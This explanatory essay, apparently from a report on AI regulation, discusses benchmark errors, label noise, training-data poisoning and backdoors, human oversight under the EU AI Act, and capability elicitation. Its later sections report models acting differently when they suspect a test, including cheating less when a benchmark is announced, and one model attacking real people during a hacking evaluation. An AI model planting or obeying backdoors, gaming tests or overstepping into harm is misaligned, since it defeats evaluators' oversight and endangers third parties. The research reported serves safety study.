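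### Why OpenAI stopped using two coding tests

In coding tests the reference is usually a program that checks the answer, so an error can be a check that rejects good work or accepts bad work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model is given a description of each problem and must change the code to solve it, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI created this set in August 2024 after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove the faulty ones.

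Many faulty problems got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team verified any issue they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a model that chose another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

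These percentages apply only to the 138 problems. About 82 of them were flawed, or 16% of the full set if none of the other 362 had a flaw. OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work but not tests that accept faulty work, since models pass those.

The company also dropped the set because of contamination, which means that models had seen the test material during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to the software's release notes. A flawless answer key would not have prevented this, because the problem was the overlap between the test data and the training data.

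OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited its 731 public problems in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them (39.1%) as possibly broken. AI agents inspected these, and a researcher made the final decision on each and judged 200 broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

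The two reviews differed most over tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of all the problems, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Nobody reported a similar review of the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so both totals may be too low. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best models were already passing 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If the engineers were right that 34.1% of the problems were broken, those models must have passed broken problems that made up at least 14% of the whole set. A high score is therefore not evidence that a test set is sound.

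### What an "error-free" claim would have to specify

A provider that calls its X-ray labels error-free would first have to specify whether they describe the image or the patient. A doctor can check a label about the image by looking at the X-ray, but checking a label about the patient may require a scan or a later diagnosis. The provider would also have to state who judged the labels, how many judges had to object before a label counted as wrong, and how they settled disagreements. If the provider removed the images on which the judges could not agree, it should report how many it removed.

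The claim would also need to state how the provider looked for errors. A review of only the labels flagged by a model leaves out the errors the model missed, so it cannot support a claim about the whole dataset without an estimate of the model's recall. Reviewing a random sample can support such a claim, with precision limited by the sample's size. Missing records and unrepresentative samples need separate statements, based on comparing the dataset with outside information, such as the hospital's list of X-rays for missing records or the ages of its patients for representativeness.

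For example, the provider could write: "Three radiologists independently checked the labels of 3,000 X-rays drawn at random from this dataset. They judged only what the image shows. No two of them rejected the same label. They could not read 25 of the images, and we count these separately. The dataset contains no patients under 18."

By the 3/n formula, this supports an error rate below about 0.1% among readable images, with 95% confidence, provided that the images are independent and the radiologists overlook nothing. Another team could repeat the check and might get a different result, but the disagreement would then be about a specific claim. A careful provider would not use the words "error-free", because the statement does not support them.

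## Whether a low error rate makes a system safer

Every tolerance rests on the assumption that fewer errors mean less harm. If the triage company cuts its wrong labels from 2,000 to 500, its software should leave fewer urgent patients waiting. Experiments support this assumption for some kinds of error but not for others. Models can learn well from data in which most labels are wrong, but a few hundred harmful documents can change a model's behaviour even when they make up less than a thousandth of a percent of its training data.

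Whether a low error rate makes a system safer depends largely on how the errors arose. A clerk who sometimes hits the wrong key makes random errors, which can affect any patient and go in either direction. A nurse who underestimates chest pain in women makes systematic errors, which repeat the same mistake on similar patients. Someone who tampers with the data plants errors to make the model behave in a particular way.

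### Why models survive random errors

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Accuracy on clean test images stayed above 90%. At the highest ratio, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, because about ten of the random ones are right by chance, and each of the nine wrong digits also gets about ten labels. Because the wrong labels are spread evenly across nine digits, their effects on the model largely cancel out, while the correct labels reinforce one another.

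The result also held when the errors favoured particular digits, as long as the right label remained the most common by at least a small margin. But the models still needed enough correct examples. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about 2,000 when there were ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones, which matters for a dataset of fixed size because every wrong label replaces a right one.

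*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that some networks can approach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, if the label errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes and their share is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The limit is 90% for ten digits. It is 50% for triage labels with two values, "urgent" and "can wait", because labels that are wrong half the time are no better than coin tosses.

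Real datasets are finite, and *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) found that their size makes a large difference. Peng and Jin made half the labels wrong but trained for longer, so that each model was trained on as many correct labels as before.

| Task | No errors added | Half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs, 1,000 classes | 73.8% | 74.8% |
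| Classifying photographs, 100 classes | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| Classifying photographs, 10 classes | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| Generating images that match the requested class | 94.1% | 40.6% |

The classifier trained on all 1.28 million photographs improved slightly, which Peng and Jin attribute to the extra training. Those trained on smaller subsets got much worse. The image generator still produced images of similar quality, but they often showed the wrong thing. Peng and Jin call language models "remarkably resilient", although a small one's uncertainty in predicting the next piece of text roughly doubled when half its training text was random.

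Accuracy may also not reflect some of the damage from wrong labels. In experiments described in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), image classifiers trained with more random labels were no longer biased toward robust features, the broad patterns that survive small changes to an image. Such a model could do well in laboratory tests but fail on images from a noisier scanner.

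### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Developers now train many language models by rewarding the answers that an automatic checker accepts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added errors to such a checker while training a model on small programming problems. When they reversed its verdicts at random 20% of the time, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained without these errors, although given the statistical uncertainty, the loss could be nearly three points.

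The errors were unusually easy to recover from, because the researchers drew them afresh each time a problem came up. A program that the checker wrongly rejected in one round would probably pass in the next. Plesner and colleagues note that they did not model a checker with persistent blind spots. They did test language models as the checker, and the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with a larger model and to 0.70 with a smaller one, in a single run each. They conclude that "aggregate error rates alone do not characterize the learning signal".

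In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied mistakes that people had actually made. They took 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that were wrong. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

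They also rechecked an earlier finding that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from answers that were all wrong. At least 16% of those "wrong" answers were right. A model trained on the rest scored 9% lower on a standard test than one trained on correct answers. The wrong answers had come from the model itself, so training rewarded it for mistakes it already tended to make.

Zhu and Kang found no "safe" level of error, but their results do not show that a 1% error rate is dangerous. More than 60% of the database examples were wrong, and when 10% of the mathematics answers were wrong, accuracy fell by only about 1.5%. The results better support the conclusion that a standards committee can infer little from a model's tolerance of random errors about its tolerance of errors that all point the same way.

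### When the test itself is wrong

Errors in test data can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model, even though they don't change the model itself. Suppose a hospital compares two triage products on 10,000 past patients. 100 of them, all women with unusual heart attack symptoms, are wrongly labelled "can wait" in the test data. Product A also marks all 100 as "can wait", while Product B correctly marks them as urgent. On the other 9,900 patients, A is right 9,500 times and B 9,550 times. Scored against the stored labels, A gets 9,600 patients right and B gets 9,550, so A appears more accurate even though B is better on both groups.

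A's answers for the 100 women count as correct in the test, so A scores 96.0% and B scores 95.5%. With correct labels, A would score 95.0% and B 96.5%. A 1% error rate in the test's labels is therefore enough to make the hospital buy the product that leaves 100 urgent patients waiting.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller compared the rankings of 34 image classifiers on the original and corrected ImageNet test labels. The overall ranking was largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, NASNet fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is inevitable, because a model that predicts the wrong original label cannot also predict the corrected one. Still, it suggests that larger models had learned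 the labellers' habits. The researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

Later studies disagree about how much rankings change. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 100 test questions about databases at random, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 AI agents. One agent's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to joint first, and another fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. Chance probably doesn't explain the change, even with only 100 questions, because the ranking on these questions before the corrections had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full test.

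In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that correcting the labels on a set of difficult photographs moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking, although about a third of the images had no correct label. The ranking stays the same if errors lower every model's score by a similar amount, but changes when some models benefit from the errors more than others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that one leading reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels on mislabelled items 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the faulty answers during training.

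Faulty labels also spread, because developers build new tests from old ones. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet test images, found about 12% of the labels wrong, and traced the same problems into test sets derived from ImageNet.

### Two datasets with the same error rate

Suppose two hospitals each supply 100,000 triage records, and each set has 1,000 wrong labels. In one set the errors are spread evenly. In the other they all fall within the 2% of records for patients who take drugs that suppress the immune system. These patients can have a serious infection with only a mild fever, and the nurses often wrongly judged that they could wait.

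| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overall error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong labels among the 2,000 patients on these drugs | 20 | 1,000 |
| Error rate among these patients | 1% | 50% |
| Error rate among the other 98,000 | 1% | 0% |

Both sets would pass a 1% limit. Software that copied every label in the concentrated set would be right for 99% of patients but wrong for half of those on the drugs.

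This is worse because the errors all go in the same direction. If 1,200 of the 2,000 patients were really urgent and the nurses marked 1,000 of these as able to wait, the records would list only 200 as urgent. A model would learn that 10% of such patients need urgent care, when 60% do. The clean records from the other 98,000 patients may not help much, because a mild fever in those patients usually has a less serious cause.

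An auditor who checked 3,000 random records would expect to find about 30 errors in either set. In the concentrated set, all of them would be among the roughly 60 sampled patients who took the drugs. The auditor would miss this problem by only counting errors, but would quickly see it by noting which patients had wrong labels. By the 3/n formula, the auditor would need about 300 error-free records from that group to show that its error rate is below 1%, and about 15,000 records to show the same for 50 groups.

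The auditor also has to know which groups to check, and the hospital may not have recorded the relevant drugs. Auditors can look for unexpected clusters among the cases where many models' predictions differ from the label. Guo found that 11.1% of ImageNet's test labels were wrong overall, but 61% were wrong among the images whose labels none of the 66 classifiers in one comparison had predicted. Like confident learning, this method works poorly if the models have learned the labellers' mistake.

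### When 250 documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the effect of errors planted in training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The planted documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A behaviour like this, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is called a backdoor.

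The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but 100 were not enough. The larger models trained on far more ordinary text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. To stop the attack, a percentage limit would therefore have to be more than 20 times stricter for the largest model than for the smallest.

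No plausible error limit is low enough to rule out a backdoor that needs only 250 planted documents. If the other documents were about as long as the planted ones, the largest model trained on roughly 155 million of them. A 1% limit would allow 1.5 million bad documents, about 6,000 times as many as the backdoor needed. A random check of 4,000 documents, the sample size in the Chinese standard, would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 250.

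The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained existing models further. Whether a backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the models still refused such requests and did about as well on standard tests.

These experiments have limits. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the safety training that developers do before release.

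Adding clean data can make planted data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists requested by other users, reducing the planted share from 100% to 4.8%, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

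They explain this as a problem of telling two causes apart. In the planted examples, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list, and the model tends to associate German with the task. The clean examples contain the same task without any influence from German, so the model associates German with the name instead.

A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. Adding clean images raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect came from the kind of clean data, not the amount. Another test used reward-hacking examples, in which a model exploits flaws in the test instead of doing the task. A mixture with only 20% planted examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt matched the planted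 examples.

It is too early to say how common this is. The experiments used two small language models and one small classifier, and Clarke and colleagues cite other work in which clean data weakened planted data or made no difference. With about 50,000 planted examples, one of their own models learned the German backdoor without any clean data. Even so, the results are a problem for any standard that lets a provider approve each dataset separately, because a dataset that does nothing harmful in a trial on its own may create a backdoor once combined with clean data. Dilution with clean data increased the harm in these experiments, whereas diluting contaminated food, which US law bans, leaves the amount of filth unchanged.

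### Which limit protects against which error

A standard could limit the error rate overall or within each group, require records of provenance (where each item came from and who could have changed it), or set a minimum performance level for the finished system.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | Protects, if there are enough correct data | Can miss concentrated errors | Does not protect |
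| Rate per group | Helps in small groups | Protects, if the auditor knows the group | Does not protect |
| Provenance | Helps little | Helps trace a shared cause | Protects partly |
| System performance | Protects, if the test labels are right | Protects, if measured by group with independent labels | Protects only if the test includes the trigger |

A strict limit on random label errors in training data may not be worth the expense. Testing the finished triage software would show whether the wrong labels had done any damage, provided the test labels were correct. Northcutt and his co-authors therefore recommend prioritizing correct labels in the test set when a developer can't ensure them everywhere. Small groups need more care because they may not have enough correct records to outweigh the wrong ones.

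If errors are systematic, error rates need limits within each group, both for the labels and for the system's results. The test labels should come from a different source than the training labels. If the same nurses labelled both, the software can repeat their mistake and still score perfectly. A hospital could instead check whether each patient needed intensive care within a day, although that measure would also miss some urgent patients. If provenance records show that most of the wrong labels came from one ward or contractor, the company can recheck the rest of that source's work.

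Limits on error rates offer almost no protection against planted errors. Ordinary performance tests help little more, because a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. Trying phrases similar to the trigger may not reveal the backdoor either. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, such phrases usually left the model's behaviour normal, though Clarke and colleagues found that a similar prompt brought out part of the misaligned behaviour.

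Provenance rules offer the most protection here, because they can keep out data that strangers could have altered. They work well for hospital records, which few people can edit, but much less well for text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. They also help if someone discovers a trigger in a product already on sale, because a provider with good provenance records can find the source of the planted data, remove everything from that source and retrain the model.

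## "Properly understand": testing knowledge of what a system can do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. The Commission had originally proposed "fully understand". For this purpose, a nurse who uses triage software understands it if she knows when to doubt it. She might know, for example, that it often underestimates how serious infections are in patients who take drugs that suppress the immune system.

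The company that makes the software should know much more, such as how many urgent patients the software misses in each age group and what it does when a patient has no blood pressure reading. But even the company may not be able to explain how the model's parameters produce a particular answer. A legal requirement to understand a system could therefore mean that the overseer knows its limits, that the provider knows what it can do, or that someone can explain scientifically how it works.

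Neither Article 14, which covers overseers, nor the Act's rules for providers of the most capable general-purpose models requires a scientific explanation of how a system works. Doctors likewise used general anaesthetics for more than a century without being able to explain fully how they work. An explanation would still be useful because it could support predictions about untested inputs, as the kill rate supports predictions in sterilisation. Nobody can yet explain a large model well enough for that, so overseers and providers depend on tests.

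### Checklist or experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether oversight complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether overseers have had adequate training, whether they know about automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and measure how often they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

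A checklist is cheap, and auditors already use similar ones for other products, but it is hard to decide what to include. Langer and colleagues point out that the possible items are endless, from the skills an overseer needs to the maximum length of a shift. A hospital could also satisfy every item while its nurses accept all of the system's outputs without thinking.

An experiment measures the law's intended outcome, and it can show which of several screen designs or training courses works best. It is also expensive and requires a lot of expertise in psychology. The results may not apply in another setting, because supervising a self-driving car requires staying alert for hours, while checking a hiring system requires recognising unfair treatment. It is unclear how often to repeat the experiment, since each software update or change of staff could alter the result.

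Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is misleading. A signed attendance sheet is good evidence that a nurse took a course but weak evidence that she would notice a dangerous mistake. It would probably be better to require experiments wherever a missed error could seriously hurt someone, even if the checklist looks good.

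The experiment also needs a sensible score. Suppose nurses at two hospitals review the software's results for the same 1,000 past patients, and the software has wrongly marked 50 urgent patients as able to wait.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients the nurses rescue | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Urgent patients still left waiting | 30 | 10 |
| Patients moved up the queue needlessly | 10 | 190 |
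| Total mistakes after review | 40 | 200 |

Hospital A makes far fewer mistakes but leaves three times as many urgent patients waiting. A nurse who distrusted every output would catch all 50 but make the software useless. As with the melanoma software, somebody has to decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake.

Small experiments provide only weak evidence. By the 3/n formula, a nurse who catches all 30 errors in a test might still miss nearly one in ten. Testers usually have to plant errors to get enough of them, and people who see a wrong output every few minutes are likely to be more alert than people who see one a month. A good test result may therefore overstate how well the same nurses do on the ward.

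Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, almost every arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue in hindsight that it chose the best possible one.

### What the draft oversight standard covers

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in Germany on 7 August 2026, and DIN took comments until 7 October. It covers AI systems in every sector. DIN's table of contents starts with risk management, where the provider identifies when a person may have to step in and how quickly they must react. The draft then covers three kinds of oversight: reviewing outputs afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. For triage, the reaction time should rule out relying on a next-morning review, which would be too late for a patient with a heart attack.

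Some clauses should be easy to check. Overseers must have ways to disregard, override or reverse an output and to bring the system to a safe state, and an inspector can try each of these. The clauses closest to "properly understand" cover training material and help in interpreting outputs. In an earlier description of the plans for the standard, VDE also expected the instructions for use to include competency requirements for overseers.

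The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias but no separate clause on testing whether overseers understand the system's limits. A test for automation bias could also check much of this understanding, since a nurse who accepts a wrong output either didn't know about the weakness or didn't act on her knowledge. How much it checks depends on which wrong outputs the testers choose. A nurse may easily spot a healthy teenager marked as urgent and still overlook a mild fever in a transplant patient. To test for the understanding that Article 14 describes, the provider would have to include wrong outputs caused by the weaknesses it already knows about.

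Article 14 also requires the provider only to supply the system in a way that "enables" overseers to understand it. So the provider is probably not in breach if a hospital throws away good training material, although the patient faces the same risk whichever of them is at fault.

### Whether explanations and training help people catch errors

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining each output helps overseers. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with the highlights. The difference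 between those two drops could be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that the explanations helped clinicians notice a bad model.

Explanations can work better when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a fallible AI. When the mazes were hard, highlighting the AI's proposed path made people less likely to accept wrong answers, because they could follow the path and see whether it hit a wall. Highlighting a patch on an X-ray doesn't make the answer easy to check in this way, because the doctor still has to decide whether the patch shows pneumonia. Triage software might work better if it showed the recorded symptom behind its result, which a nurse can confirm by asking the patient.

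General training in AI doesn't make people immune to automation bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of AI training. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, while those whose advice contained none scored 84.9%. The study had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

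Experience of a system's failures may be more useful than a general course. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in a 2008 laboratory study that people checked an automated adviser more carefully if it had sometimes failed during their training. The study had only 24 participants, and the effect was too weak to rule out overreliance. Still, the result suggests that the oversight standard could require training to include real examples of the system being wrong.

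### How the Code of Practice tests what a provider knows

A provider of triage software can test its one task thoroughly, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended list of capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with this by starting from harms. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Georgetown's CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

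Every provider that signs the Code must examine four risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, for instance in records of past incidents, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. The scenarios turn a vague question about what the model can do into narrower ones. For a cyberattack, the provider might test whether the model can find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and avoid detection. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to look for unanticipated abilities.

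Providers run light tests, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of computing power used in training. They must carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They sort the results into risk tiers, each with its own safeguards, and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. As in the draft risk management standard, the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

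A provider that doesn't test a model thoroughly could easily miss a dangerous ability. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that careful prompts or access to outside tools can improve a finished model's performance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, limits the risk that the model deceives its testers, and matches what people who might misuse the model could do. For example, if criminals could give a model hacking tools and further training, testers should do the same.

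The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists these as when the model is comparable to one already proven safe, and when the provider can't find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They need that version because a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to.

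The results go into a Model Report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must receive this report before the model goes on the market. The report covers how the provider identified, analysed and reduced the risks. It also has to describe how the testers elicited the model's abilities and under what foreseeable conditions the argument for its safety would stop holding. An official can use these details to spot a weak test, which a score alone would not reveal. Even so, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

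### A high score can hide unreliable performance

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test's result depends on what the test counts. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all, that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to get at least one of 16 answers in a group right (four per question), and how likely it was to get all 16 right.

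| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The left-hand column shows what the models can do at least sometimes, and on that measure the best and worst models score almost the same. The right-hand column shows what they do every time, and there the gap is very large. The researchers picked questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

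A system's best performance is the right measure for assessing cyberattack risk, because an attacker can discard failed attempts. A hospital needs to know the system's worst performance, since any failure could affect a patient. Kelly and colleagues criticise ordinary benchmarks for emphasising best performance. That emphasis suits the dangerous capabilities in the Code, but it would mislead an overseer who used a benchmark score to judge how often the system can be trusted.

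The results also show that passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass a very similar one. On one question about the position of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three variants were wrong. Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail similar ones.

Overseers can't rely on their own sense of difficulty either. People did worst on mathematical and language questions and best on pictures, while the models did worst on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the tasks people found easier. A supervisor who double-checks only the cases she would find hard could miss the model's errors. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered somewhat different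 sets of questions.

The amount of reasoning that testers allow can change the result more than the choice of model. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of groups with no reasoning before answering, and in 44.7% with a high reasoning setting. For Gemini 4 Neon, the setting made almost no difference. Testers can't assume that a quick test will give roughly the same result as a thorough one, which is a good argument for the Code's demand for strong elicitation.

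### Models that suspect they are being tested

Testing a product assumes that it will behave the same way afterwards. This may not hold for an AI model, which may recognise a test and behave differently during it. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

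*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between a model noticing a test and behaving differently because of it. Noticing is harmless if the model then behaves as usual. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better or the worse. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

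*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how large the effect could be. The task tempted models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A provider that measured 7% in an obvious test would underestimate the ordinary rate almost fivefold. The work took a couple of days and used one very artificial task, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

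A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. During a UK AISI evaluation of hacking ability in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

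Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the test was a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model recognised the test, because that recognition may be why it behaved well. The same asymmetry applies to a claim that data are "free of errors".

The Code requires providers to monitor their models once they are on sale, to catch what tests miss. Monitoring may also be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that allow a monitor, often another AI model, to catch a system doing something wrong were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

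### When experts disagree about a threshold

Reviews of Anthropic's safety case give some idea of how well an outsider can judge what a developer knows. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would help them do harm unnoticed. It also listed reasons this could be wrong, including that the models might detect tests more often than the company believed.

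In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

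The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. In November, METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

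The Code's risk tiers work only if someone can tell when a model has entered one. In this case, a developer and a well-informed evaluator could not settle whether a threshold had been crossed, even though both had seen much private evidence. Others can't easily check who was right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

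The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that auditors are being asked to verify claims that nobody yet knows how to state properly. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. If she is right, an auditor can check that a provider ran the tests the Code requires, but not that the tests were enough.

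### When limited knowledge is enough

A test shows the limits of a capability only under the conditions tested. Suppose a model fails at a cyberattack in 300 independent attempts. By the 3/n formula, its success rate is probably below 1% per attempt with the same prompts, tools, reasoning time and version of the model. A rate of 0.5% would still produce 300 straight failures 22% of the time, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. The rate could also be higher with better tools, or if the model had underperformed because it detected the test.

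Demanding knowledge of everything a system can do would bring back the impossible requirement that the legislators dropped. A provider who controls the conditions of use doesn't need to know how the system behaves in untested conditions outside them. Regulators similarly approve medicines for particular patients at particular doses without knowing the effect of every dose on everyone.

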